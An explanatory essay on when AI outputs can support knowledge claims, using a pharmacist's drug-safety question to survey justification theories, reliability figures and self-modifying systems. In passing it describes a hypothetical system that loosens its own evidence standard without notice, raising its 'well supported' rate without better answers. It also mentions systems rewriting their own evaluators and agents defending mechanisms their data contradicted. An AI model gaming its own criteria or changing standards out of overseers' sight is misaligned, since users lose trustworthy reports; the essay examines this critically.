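# When AI Outputs Can Support Knowledge Claims: Justification, Observation and External Checks

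## Knowledge, justification and standards that can change

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the support that beliefs need. Its questions arise for artificial intelligence whenever someone wants to treat an output as known rather than merely likely or useful. A statement presented as known is a knowledge claim. Its justification is whatever makes it well supported, and a standard of justification is the rule for deciding whether that support is enough.

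Suppose a pharmacist asks an AI system whether two drugs are safe to give together. The system answers "yes" and labels the answer "well supported". In March it used that label only when two independent trials agreed. It has since changed its own rule and now requires only one trial. The answer may well be right, but the pharmacist still has to decide whether the label supports the claim at all, given that the system can change the label's requirements.

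A revisable standard is one that the system, its developer or its users can change. Whether such a standard can justify anything, and whether it would need support from an observation that nothing is allowed to overturn or a test from outside the system, depends on what justification is and where it comes from.

### Why a true answer is not yet knowledge

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) uses a coin flip to explain why justification is needed. William flips a coin and feels sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. When it does, his belief is correct, but he didn't know it would land tails. A system that printed "yes" for every pair of drugs would likewise be right whenever the pair happened to be safe.

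Edmund Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Hetherington (2018), in *Knowing What Knowing Is*, retells an older case from Bertrand Russell that illustrates the problem. Someone reads 9:12 on a wall clock and correctly believes that it is 9:12, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. A lifetime of relying on clocks seems to justify the belief, but it is true only by coincidence.

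An obvious repair is to require that knowledge not rest on a false presupposition, such as the presupposition that the clock is running. The University of Edinburgh (2024) explains that it is difficult to define "presupposition" in a way that rules out the clock case without also ruling out many beliefs that plausibly count as knowledge, since these also have something false in the background. A narrower repair forbids only inference from a falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which a man sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there, while a real dog stands hidden a few feet away. His belief involves no inference, but it is true by luck. No analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance.

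A language model can be right in nearly the same way as a stopped clock. Its training text ends at some date. Suppose it names a town's mayor, who lost office after that date and later won it back. The name is correct and plenty of text supports it, but the same text would have supported the same name while someone else held office. Robert Nozick used this kind of reasoning to propose a condition on knowledge called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. Whether or not sensitivity completes the definition of knowledge, it gives the pharmacist a useful question to ask: what would the system have returned if the drugs were dangerous together?

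### The regress of reasons

A reason given to justify a belief may itself need justification. The pharmacist asks why the answer deserves belief, and learns that a trial found no harmful interaction. The evidence for that finding is a database of trials, and the reason to trust the database is that its editors check entries against the published papers. Peter Klein's *Infinitism* sets out three forms such a chain can take: it stops at a reason with no further reason behind it, returns to a reason already used, or goes on without end. Stopping looks arbitrary, returning to an earlier reason assumes the thing in question, and an endless chain seems to leave every reason dependent on the next.

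The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* states a principle that gives rise to the chain of justification. To have justification for believing P on the basis of evidence E, a person needs justification for E and justification for believing that E makes P probable. Someone who predicts that Fred will soon die because a line on his palm is short fails the second requirement. The line may be short, but the person has no reason to connect palm lines with length of life. Some philosophers reject the second requirement as too strong. They hold that a person can have justification without believing that E makes P probable, although defending a claim to justification requires that belief.

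A machine's standard belongs in that clause. A rule that accepts one trial amounts to a general claim that one trial makes safety probable enough. When the system changes the rule, it replaces that claim with another, and anyone defending the label has to defend the new claim.

Foundationalists reply to the regress by saying that the chain of justification stops at basic beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs. All other justified beliefs rest on these. Descartes is the usual example of a philosopher who wanted basic beliefs that could not be mistaken. Very few beliefs, such as "I exist", meet that standard, and none about drugs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges such a foundation far too thin to build on, so a usable foundationalism has to accept starting points that could be wrong. Applied to a machine, it implies that support must trace back to something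 like a measurement, and that a sentence does not become a starting point merely because the system generated it.

Klein asks what makes a belief a proper place for a chain of reasons to stop. He imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who treats any belief formed on a Wednesday as basic. Nobody holds this view, because there is no reason to think that beliefs formed on Wednesdays are more likely to be true than those formed on Fridays. We can ask of any other proposed mark of a basic belief whether having it makes the belief more likely to be true. If the answer is "no" or "I don't know", the belief is in jeopardy. If the answer is "yes", it supplies a further reason for the belief, so the chain has not stopped. The same question applies if the proposed mark is that a model reported more than 90 per cent confidence.

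Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by belonging to a set of beliefs that support one another, with the support coming from the set as a whole rather than from a chain of reasons. On this view, agreement among a system's answers would itself count in their favour. But a set of statements can be coherent and still be false. *The Structure of Justification* finds that the need for a connection to truth causes problems for coherentism and infinitism, while foundationalists who include that connection in their account have trouble drawing the boundaries of justification in the right place. The worry is acute for language models because training on text mainly teaches them which sentences go together, which makes coherence about the easiest thing for them to produce.

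Klein defends infinitism, the view that every reason is open to further question. In his view, finding a reason for a belief adds support to it, even before anyone has found a reason for that reason. Reasoning can therefore create support as well as pass it along, and a person needs "enough" reasons but never all of them. How many are enough depends on the context, and Klein concedes that he has not worked this out.

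Klein grants that a reason formed in an unreliable way cannot lead to knowledge, so his view does not favour language models merely because they can generate another reason each time a user asks for one. Their fluent replies are worth little unless whatever produces them tends to get things right.

Susan Haack, writing in Partisan Review (1995), thinks that foundationalism fails because experience alone does not justify enough beliefs to support all the others, and that coherentism fails because it gives experience no role. Her theory, foundherentism, combines the two and models evidence on a crossword puzzle, in which the clues correspond to experience and the completed entries to background beliefs. Crossing entries support each other, but a solver cannot write in just any words that fit the grid (University of Southampton, *Justification*). Tramel (2007) argues in *Haack’s foundherentism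 is a foundationalism* that her theory is still foundationalist. The pharmacist does not need to settle that dispute, since on either reading the clues come from outside the grid. A language model can produce statements that fit together perfectly, and the pharmacist would still need to check them against experience.

Haack uses the crossword analogy to argue against the idea that standards of evidence merely belong to a community. People who disagree about what counts as evidence may share a standard but have different background beliefs, like solvers who have already filled in different entries. Similarly, an AI system that stops counting trials from a certain journal may have received a report that the journal published invented data, in which case its verdicts have changed but its standard has not. Haack also separates criteria for good evidence from guidelines for conducting an inquiry,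 which she compares to criteria for judging roses and instructions for growing them. A system that starts searching four databases instead of two has changed how it conducts an inquiry, not its criteria for good evidence.

### Available reasons and reliable processes

Philosophers also disagree about whether the things that justify a belief must be internal to the person who holds it. Internalists say they must. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, distinguish two versions of this view. One says the person must have some special access to whatever justifies the belief. The other, which they prefer, says that whatever justifies the belief must be part of the person's mental life. This second version implies that two people who are exactly alike mentally have justification for exactly the same beliefs.

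Feldman and Conee argue from pairs of cases. Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned lobby and believe that today will be very warm because they read it in yesterday's newspaper. When Bob steps outside and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. The weather is the same for both men, so Feldman and Conee attribute the difference to what is now in Bob's mind.

Externalists hold that facts outside the mind can affect whether a belief is justified. The best-known version is reliabilism, and Goldman (1979) gives its classic statement in *What Is Justified Belief?*. He notices that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization tend to produce error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. He proposes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief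 can be false. The believer also need not be able to state the justification. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence can still be justified in believing it after forgetting the evidence.

Reasoning cannot turn false premises into reliable conclusions. Goldman therefore requires reasoning to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The inputs need their own justification. An AI system that summarizes trial reports faithfully may be conditionally reliable, but if someone gives it a forged report, its summary will repeat the fabricated findings.

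Goldman also admits that he cannot say exactly how broadly to describe a process. A process described so narrowly that it happens only once is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. "Answers from this system", "answers from this system about drugs with published trials" and "this answer" could have three different success rates. Reliability, the share of a source's answers that are true, is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of question under stated conditions.

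Laurence BonJour's clairvoyance cases are the standard objection to reliabilism. In a version from Florida International University's *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour*, Samantha believes she is clairvoyant, with no reason for or against this, and comes to believe that the President is in New York despite evidence that he is elsewhere. He is in New York, and her power may even be reliable, but she still seems irresponsible to believe he is there. A pharmacist who relies on an untested system is in a similar position.

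Reliabilists can answer that this shows something about responsibility and nothing about justification. But even if reliability alone confers justification, a person making a decision cannot act on reliability that nobody has any evidence of. So the pharmacist needs both a process that works and some reason to think it works, whether the pharmacist or the system counts as the knower.

### Fallible, revisable and arbitrary

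Much of the suspicion of changeable standards comes from confusing fallibility, revisability and arbitrariness. A standard is fallible if it can pass a false answer or reject a true one. It is revisable if someone or something can change it. A change is arbitrary if no good reason supports it. A good reason bears on how well the standard separates true answers from false ones, or on how serious a mistake would be. Users' liking to see the label more often could explain a change, but it is not a good reason in this sense.

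A standard can be fallible without being revisable. Suppose the developer builds the two-trial rule into a device that accepts no updates. The rule can still go wrong, because two trials can both mislead, but nobody can correct it. A standard can also be revisable without being arbitrary. Suppose a hospital follows up 100 answers that passed the one-trial rule and 100 that passed the two-trial rule, and later studies contradict 30 of the first group and 8 of the second. If the two groups covered similar questions, the hospital has an excellent reason to go back to two trials.

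A belief can be unjustified even if it could not have been false or its holder cannot doubt it. Goldman describes Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief could not have been false, but he has no justification for it. Goldman also describes a religious fanatic who cannot doubt the tenets of his faith, but his inability to doubt them does nothing to support them. Klein adds that a belief can be certain enough for knowledge and still be open to further questions.

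The fact that a standard can change therefore doesn't show that it justifies nothing. That conclusion also requires the premise that the changes happen without good reason, which can be investigated. The pharmacist should find out why the system went from two trials to one. A record of how answers fared under each rule would be a good basis for the change. If the only basis is the system's own assessment, made by the new rule, the support is circular because it depends on the new rule being reliable.

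### Where a language model's answers come from

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions match what people wrote. At this stage, whether a statement is true affects the model only to the extent that it affected what people wrote.

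Developers then train the model further using a reward, which is a score for each output. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic test, such as checking whether a program runs correctly. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If raters prefer confident answers, the model will give confident answers more often, whether or not they are true.

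The third ingredient is the material supplied at the time of use, which consists of the question, the developer's instructions, any attached documents, and results from tools such as a search engine. This material varies from one request to the next, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed. The two-trial rule might be a line in the instructions, which an operator can quickly read and edit. It might also be a tendency that training left in the weights, where nobody can read it directly.

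The pharmacist first identifies the exact claim and what would justify it. Next, the pharmacist finds out which standards can change and who can change them, traces the support back to observation, and considers how much support agreement among the system's own outputs adds. The pharmacist then decides how firmly to hold the observations and whether any should be beyond revision. After that, the pharmacist can choose an external check, a test whose result the system neither produces nor controls. Proofs and programs can be checked mechanically, while a claim about two drugs in a human body calls for an experiment. The check takes resources and is sometimes wrong, so the pharmacist has to work out how valuable it is and how often to use it before deciding whether to trust the system.

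## Stating the claim and choosing what would justify it

The pharmacist asked whether two drugs are safe to give together, and the system answered "yes". That answer is too vague to judge because it leaves out the doses, the patients and the harm, so almost any study result would fit some meaning of "safe". A study could contradict a more specific claim, such as "In adults with normal kidney function, taking drug A with drug B at the usual doses for 30 days causes serious bleeding in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000."

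When rewriting the answer, the pharmacist must also decide whether the claim is about the literature or about patients. A thorough search can settle whether "No published trial reports an interaction" is true. The same search supports "The drugs do not interact" only if the trials were large enough to detect the harm. Suppose the only trial had 200 patients and none of them bled seriously. If the true rate were 1 in 100, a trial of that size would still find no serious bleeding about 13 per cent of the time, so the result is far too weak to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000". The pharmacist should settle the wording before looking for support, because otherwise it is tempting to narrow the claim to fit the evidence found.

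The claim also needs to specify who or what has the knowledge. People who say "the AI knows" may mean only that someone could learn the answer from it. John Greco, speaking at UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), described four models of how generative AI might produce or pass on knowledge: as an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent, or part of a group agent. The user is the knower in the instrument model, while the AI system is the knower in the artificial-agent model. Greco suspects that different models suit different technologies.

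### Whether the system knows

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, formalized five philosophical definitions of knowledge so that they could apply to a language model. Each gives a different meaning to "the model knows that p", where p is any statement. Their tb-knowledge requires true belief, and j-knowledge requires justification as well. V-knowledge appeals to intellectual virtue, and p-knowledge to successful prediction. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, read the remaining definition, g-knowledge, as generating p, whether or not p is true or justified.

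The definitions need different tests. To test for true belief, someone has to establish p independently and then find out whether the model believes it. Krzanowski and Lipińska discuss a proposal that a model believes p if it consistently affirms p, its paraphrases and whatever follows from it. A model that answers "yes" to both "Are A and B safe together?" and "Must patients on A always avoid B?" would fail. But passing wouldn't show that the belief is justified, since a model could affirm a lucky guess just as consistently.

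Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred and whether language models can know things. Their answers can show how specialists use the word "know", but not whether a particular model meets any of the definitions.

Krzanowski and Lipińska deny that language models know anything in the traditional sense. They take belief to be a mental state, which machines lack. They also argue that a model's written-out reasoning describes how the model formed an answer but doesn't establish that the answer is correct, and that statistical patterns in text, rather than facts, guide the output. They conclude that attributing human knowledge to a model is a category mistake, and propose the term "knowledgeS" for what models have instead. But they use the term for a model's outputs in one place and for the correlations stored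 inside it in another, so it's unclear what to examine to find out whether a model has knowledgeS about a particular drug.

Their denial also depends on defining knowledge as justified true belief. They set aside alternative definitions, and they acknowledge that reliabilism could allow for machines that know. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, which she treats as a possible internal structure that causes and explains what a model does.

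The pharmacist doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a system that knows the answer is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it knows or is guessing.

### Instruments and testimony

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. He compares this to relying on a scientific instrument and to relying on another person's word, and finds that neither comparison quite fits.

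A person relying on a thermometer needs its readings to follow the temperature under the conditions of use, and needs some evidence that they do, which calibration against known temperatures supplies. A speaker must be competent and honest, and ordinarily must also be answerable for what they say. Vandenburgh points out that machine-learning algorithms lack the transparent, well-understood computations of most instruments, and that people cannot hold them accountable as they would a speaker.

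The comparison with instruments is even weaker for language models. A thermometer that reads correctly at 10 and 30 degrees will probably read correctly at 20. But users can ask a language model about anything, and no comparable scale places a question about two blood thinners between two questions that the model answered correctly. To treat the model as an instrument, the pharmacist therefore needs a record of how well it has answered questions much like this one.

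Edward Mark's talk at UC Irvine offered a version of the testimony model that puts a person back in the speaker's place. He treats a language model's output as an indirect report of what some speaker would say in response to the prompt. A user is justified in believing p on the basis of that output if four conditions hold:

- The speaker is an authority on the subject.
- There is an utterance in which the speaker asserts p.
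- The model reliably reports what that assertion means.
- The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of it.

For the pharmacist, this means finding out who asserted that the drugs are safe together and where. If a named pharmacologist asserted it in a published review, the pharmacist can read the review. But an AI model can combine material from many sources into a statement that nobody has made. Mark's conditions don't cover such a statement, so the pharmacist has only the instrument model, which requires a performance record.

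### Reliability or accessible reasons

Users of computer simulations, which are programs that calculate how a system such as the atmosphere behaves, usually cannot inspect the computation as a substitute for checking its performance record. Durán and Formanek (2018) explain why in *Grounds for trust*. They start from Paul Humphreys's idea that a process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which they interpret as steps in a justification. To know them all, the person would need to be able to access every step, and the steps would have to be finite in number and checkable by that person in a finite time. Someone who understands the hardware could do this for a program that prints "hello world", but no human could do it for most scientific computing.

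If justification required that survey, almost nobody would be justified in believing a simulation's result. Durán and Formanek instead propose computational reliabilism, which applies reliabilism to such programs and uses evidence from outside the computation to show that it is reliable. They name four sources of evidence. Verification and validation check that the program computes what its designers intended and that its results match the thing simulated. Robustness analysis tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions. The other two are the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

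Durán's later *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to algorithms generally. Under its working definition, a reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it using diverse "reliability indicators". *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarizes Durán's three categories of indicator as technical robustness, computer-based scientific practice, and the social construction of reliability.

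"Most of the time" is a weak standard for drug safety, since 51 per cent would meet it. In the social category, a hospital's continued use of a system is evidence of reliability if the hospital tracks the system's errors and would stop using it over too many of them. Continued use is not evidence of reliability if the hospital keeps the system because it is cheap.

A model's own confidence score is a poor substitute for these indicators. Šekrst observes in *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”* that such a score applies to the output and doesn't measure how reliable the inputs are. Fabricated answers, like correct ones, reach the user because the model assigned them high probability.

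Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliability matters but is not enough for reflective knowledge, which is true belief with access to well-grounded reasons. On this view, a language model at best reliably transmits information whose grounds someone else established. Hila sets three conditions for reflective knowledge. People must understand the basis on which a claim counts as true. When they don't, they must consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. They also have a duty to apply both standards in the fields where they are competent. Hila fears that people who accept reliable answers without understanding them will gradually lose the ability to meet these conditions.

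One reply is that the demand for accessible reasons has to stop somewhere. A pharmacist who reads the trial report still depends on the statisticians who analysed the data and the laboratory that tested the blood samples. Hila's condition about evaluating sources allows for this dependence, and it calls for much the same evidence as a reliabilist's indicators. A validation study, for example, is a reason the pharmacist can read and cite.

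The two sides are closer than they appear, at least for someone deciding whether to use an answer, because both want evidence of the system's performance. Hila also wants the pharmacist to understand, where possible, why the drugs are safe together, and I think this understanding has a practical benefit that a success rate lacks.

 Someone who knows that the body clears both drugs through the kidneys will notice that a patient with kidney failure may be an exception.

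### Whether the answer could easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh thinks a reliable algorithm can still fail to give its users knowledge. He describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest x-rays, using images of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another. The model scores extremely well in testing, partly because it has learned differences between the collections, such as the space above a patient's shoulders. Some of its correct diagnoses therefore depend on how the patient happened to stand. He compares such cases to a court that holds a bus company responsible for a crash only because it runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. The court would probably be right, but it wouldn't know that this company's bus was involved.

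The safety condition is meant to capture what is missing. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. More exactly, let w be the actual situation, d(w, w′) measure how different another situation w′ is from w, and ε be the limit on what counts as nearby. A person's belief that p is safe if p is true in every situation w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the person still believes p.

The hard part is choosing d. Vandenburgh shows that comparing images pixel by pixel is inadequate. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes many pixels but hardly changes the situation. And if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the two images would be identical even though the situations were very different.

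Researchers can still test for particular failures. In work that Vandenburgh cites, DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' images, and the model performed worse. But a model can use an irrelevant feature and still be safe. Vandenburgh imagines a model that is given x and an irrelevant y, each either 0 or 1, and must report the value of x. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports 1 when z exceeds 0.5. Changing y can change z, but z is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1, so the answer is always right.

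The definition is too permissive for drug claims, because whether two drugs interact does not vary between nearby situations. If they are harmless together, the belief that they are harmless is true in all of those situations, so it counts as safe even if the pharmacist formed it by tossing a coin. The pharmacist should ask instead whether the same method could easily have given a false answer to a similar question. *Saving safety from counterexamples* likewise defends a version of safety that is relative to the method used to form the belief.

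Nikolaj Pedersen argued at UC Irvine that many true beliefs based on AI fail the safety condition and so are not knowledge. He drew on research into adversarial examples, inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system err. If changing a few pixels would have produced a false label, it seems that a person who believed the correct label could easily have been wrong.

Vandenburgh had already answered this kind of argument. People are also easy to fool, for instance with a mule painted to look like a zebra, yet visitors to an ordinary zoo can know they are looking at zebras. A possible trick matters only where someone is likely enough to try it. Altered pixels may be a minor risk for a hospital that controls access to its image files but a serious one for a website that accepts pictures from strangers.

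That reply works for deliberate tampering, but some errors occur without it. Vandenburgh gives the example of a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. It may do well where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one of those with SARS. The number of AI-based beliefs that Pedersen's conclusion covers therefore depends on where people use the systems.

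Bogardus argues that knowledge need not be safe. Suppose a nurse reads a patient's potassium level from a working analyser that was about to jam and repeat an old value. The reading is correct and the machine produced it properly, so the nurse seems to know the level, even though the belief could easily have been false. A defender of method-relative safety can answer that reading a jammed analyser is a different method. This preserves the safety condition, but the defender must then explain when two methods are the same.

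### Choosing the right success rate

The same problem affects any figure for reliability. Vandenburgh says that the probability of forming a true belief from a model equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". Someone has to choose that set, which is known as the reference class. Suppose a hospital follows up 1,000 of the system's answers about drug combinations and sorts them by whether the question was routine or unusual.

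| Kind of question | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Unusual | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The pharmacist's question is unusual because it concerns a rarely prescribed drug, so the relevant accuracy figure is 68 per cent. The 95 per cent figure draws on successes with other kinds of question. The system gets roughly one in three unusual questions wrong, which is far too many for the pharmacist to claim knowledge based on its record alone.

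This mistake can stay hidden for a long time. If the next 1,000 questions contain the same mixture, the overall rate will again be about 95 per cent, which will seem to confirm the figure. But the same system's overall rate would fall to 83 per cent at a specialist clinic where half the questions were unusual.

The hospital can find the mistake sooner by following up unusual answers separately. If the 95 per cent figure applied to them, a sample of 20 would contain one error on average, and would contain four or more less than 2 per cent of the time. At the true accuracy of 68 per cent, it would contain four or more about 92 per cent of the time. These figures assume that one error does not make another more likely.

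The hospital has to define "unusual" before anyone marks the answers. Otherwise it could put every wrong answer in the unusual group and report a perfect score for the rest. It also can't keep dividing the groups until each contains only cases exactly like the pharmacist's, because small groups provide little evidence. Suppose six of the 100 unusual questions concerned transplant patients and the system answered all six correctly. A system with a 68 per cent success rate would do that about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that it does better on transplant patients. Unless there is another reason to expect a difference, a pharmacist with a question about a transplant patient should assume a success rate close to 68 per cent until the hospital has followed up more answers about such patients.

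## Finding which standards the system can revise

The hospital's 68 per cent success rate for unusual questions describes the system as it was when it answered them. If the system has since moved from two trials to one, the figure may no longer apply, so the pharmacist has to find out what changed. "The system updated itself" is too vague, since it could mean that the system learned a new drug name or adopted a new definition of success.

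### What changes when a system changes itself

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes functional rules, which govern what a system does, from modification mechanisms, which change those rules, and evaluation criteria, which determine whether a change is worth keeping. When a developer trains a language model, the weights play the part of rules, the algorithm that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the formula that scores the model's predictions is a criterion. In simplified notation,

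R′ = M(R, N, W),

where R is the old rule, R′ the new one, M the mechanism, N the criterion and W the state of the outside world. Changing M or N has further-reaching effects than changing R, because M and N shape every later version of R.

Koch sorts systems into four regimes by the deepest part that changes. In the fixed regime, none of these parts changes during the period in question, though the pharmacist's system might still give a new answer because it received a new document. In the local regime, a low-level rule changes, as when the system learns to search one trial database before another. In the structural regime, the change reaches a mechanism or a rule that controls other rules, such as the way the system learns from pharmacists' corrections. In the evaluative regime, the system changes a criterion it had been using to select or judge its own changes.

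Moving from two trials to one is not necessarily an example of the evaluative regime, because the two-trial rule is used to judge answers, whereas Koch's criteria are used to judge changes to the system. Koch draws a similar distinction in discussing metacognitive therapy, in which patients revise beliefs about their own thinking, such as "worrying protects me". Such a revision is structural unless the patient has been using the belief to choose among other revisions. Likewise, the two-trial rule becomes a criterion in Koch's sense if the system keeps whichever changes to itself lead to more "well supported" labels. If 600 of 1,000 answers met the two-trial rule and 850 meet the one-trial rule, the system's score rises from 60 to 85 per cent without any change in the answers.

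Whether a system modifies itself depends on where someone draws its boundary. When a trainer alters a model's weights, the change can count as self-modification if "the system" includes the training process, but not if the trainer is outside the system. Koch asks only that people state the boundary and keep to it. For the pharmacist, a success rate measured before the change is out of date wherever the boundary lies. But the boundary matters when a vendor claims that the change passed an independent test, because a test that the system itself runs is not independent.

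Koch also argues that some criterion has to stay fixed while anyone judges a change. If a system replaces criterion N with N′, either N or something else was used to approve the replacement, and whoever defends the change has to say which criterion was used. That criterion can itself be revised later, as long as something else stays fixed during the revision. Koch's paper is a classification and reports no experiments, but this principle follows from what judging involves, because a result has no definite meaning if the pass mark changes during the test.

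A different verdict alone does not show which part changed. The pharmacist could rerun old questions with the old documents, several times each because a model's answers can vary from run to run. If the new verdicts consistently differ from the old ones, new evidence cannot be the cause. The pharmacist could then check the system's settings, preferably with the developer's help. Koch points out that engineers can often read and alter parts of an AI system that the system itself may have no way of representing. A language model asked about its own rule can fluently describe a rule that it does not follow.

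### Where the standards sit

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the results. The harness includes the model's instructions, memory and tools. People can inspect and edit it, and so can the agent if it has permission. Other standards are in evaluators, which score outputs during training or use.

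| Where the standard sits | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Use the label only when two independent trials agree" | The operator, and the system if it can edit its instructions |
| Stored memory | A note not to rely on a certain journal | The system, the operator, and users whose remarks it stores |
| Written principles | A training document that tells the model to admit doubt | The developer |
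| Learned reward model | A model that predicts how highly raters would score an answer | The developer, and raters indirectly |
| Automated grader | A second model that scores answers against a checklist | Whoever writes the checklist or chooses the model, which may be the system |
| Test suite | 500 drug questions with reference answers | Anyone, or any program, that can edit the file |

An edit to the instructions can affect the next answer, while a new reward model changes the weights only when the developer retrains the system. Memory is easy to overlook because people rarely think of a stored note as a standard. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 research setup in which agents kept traces of earlier failures. The traces sped up later work but could also keep a capable agent from trying other approaches.

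Most published systems do not change their final criterion. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what a system improves and who validates the improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal guides the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Systems that rewrite their own evaluators without human review are rare. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside companies.

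The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) shows how much a system can change while its criterion stays fixed. Its coding agents modify their own code, including the code that produces later improvements, but they do not choose the benchmark whose scores determine their ranking. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. The 2025 version uses benchmark scores instead of proof.

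*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that also searches for better evaluators. A new evaluator can take over only after passing a check against ground truth that does not depend on the evaluators. It is debatable whether this belongs to the evaluative regime. Koch finds no uncontroversial artificial example of that regime, and treats changes under a fixed higher criterion as falling short of it. The Red Queen system revises its criterion if the evaluator counts as the criterion, but if the ground truth does, the evaluator is just another adjustable part. Either way, a user should find out who established the ground truth and who can edit it.

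### Does revisability defeat justification?

The argument that it does starts with the label's track record. The hospital's evidence about the label comes from following up past answers that were given the label under the old standard. Once the standard changes, the label the pharmacist sees has no track record.

Using the new standard to justify itself would also be circular. If the rise from 60 to 85 per cent proved that the one-trial rule is better, a rule that required no trials would be even better, because every answer would pass.

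A standard that could change but hasn't is a problem only if it could change without the pharmacist finding out. If the developer locks the system to one version and keeps a reliable log, the pharmacist can see that the standard in force today is the one the hospital tested.

The main reply is that people revise their standards too, and sometimes know more as a result. Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors judged most treatments by clinical experience. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that assigned patients to treatment at random, and over the following decades randomized trials became the usual requirement for new drugs. The change was justified because random assignment stops doctors from choosing the patients they expect to do well for a new treatment, which can make the treatment look better than it is.

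Doctors could recognize this as a good reason without first accepting the new standard. They already knew that a fair comparison needs similar patients, and a death counted as a death under either standard. The change also exposed errors that the old standard had missed. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives. In 1989 a randomized trial found that patients taking two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. If medicine had permanently accepted a steadier heartbeat as proof of benefit, doctors would have had no reason to stop prescribing them.

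That example shows that revision doesn't always destroy justification, but it doesn't vindicate every revision. Medicine changed its standard slowly and in public, with critics free to object, whereas an AI system can change a rule overnight and without notice.

Freezing a standard also prevents anyone from repairing it if it is bad. Chen and colleagues call one form of this problem "frame lock-in", in which a system works accurately and stably towards an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. For example, a rule that counts trials might keep approving a drug combination that is dangerous for frail patients, because the trials excluded them, and the system's own scores would still look fine. Chen and colleagues concede that the evidence for frame lock-in is scattered. Their examples include agents in simulated physics experiments that reached the right answer while defending a mechanism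 that their own data contradicted.

### Keeping every level open to correction

If any standard could be wrong, a second standard added to check the first could be wrong too. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, starts from this difficulty in *Learning Normativity*, a proposal for systems that learn what is correct without any perfectly reliable source of instruction. His main example is language. Nearly everyone learns to speak correctly, even though children hear plenty of mistakes, their teachers are sometimes wrong, and linguists still cannot write down all the rules of grammar.

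Demski concludes that no single kind of feedback in machine learning, whether a rating, a rule or a demonstration, deserves complete trust. He also concludes that people cannot write a perfect loss function, the formula whose value training reduces, at any level. A developer who cannot specify the right goal might have the system learn it, but then has to specify how the system should learn. Having the system learn how to learn moves the problem up another level. Demski thinks each step gains something, so he wants systems to learn at every level and share what they learn across levels.

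One ingredient is feedback that the system treats as evidence but not as conclusive. Suppose the system gives a 20 per cent probability (odds of 1 to 4) to the hypothesis that its one-trial rule is too lax. A pharmacist then reports a failure that would be nine times more likely if the rule were too lax than if it were not. The odds rise to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 per cent. If the report later turns out to concern a different drug, the system can reverse the change. Demski also wants systems to learn how good the feedback is, for example by discovering that a person's feedback gets worse just before lunch.

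In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski explains why a separate overseer is not enough. Suppose one part of a system produces ideas and another learns from people which ideas are harmful. If people cannot correct the second part, it can go wrong in the same ways as the first. Demski therefore wants people to be able to criticize the whole process, including whatever handles their criticism.

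A system that interprets its own feedback could interpret it in a harmful way, so Demski says that it must begin with trustworthy, if simple, interpretations. People would also need much better tools for seeing how a system reaches its conclusions. Demski's proposal sets a goal for research but does not show that a working system can meet it.

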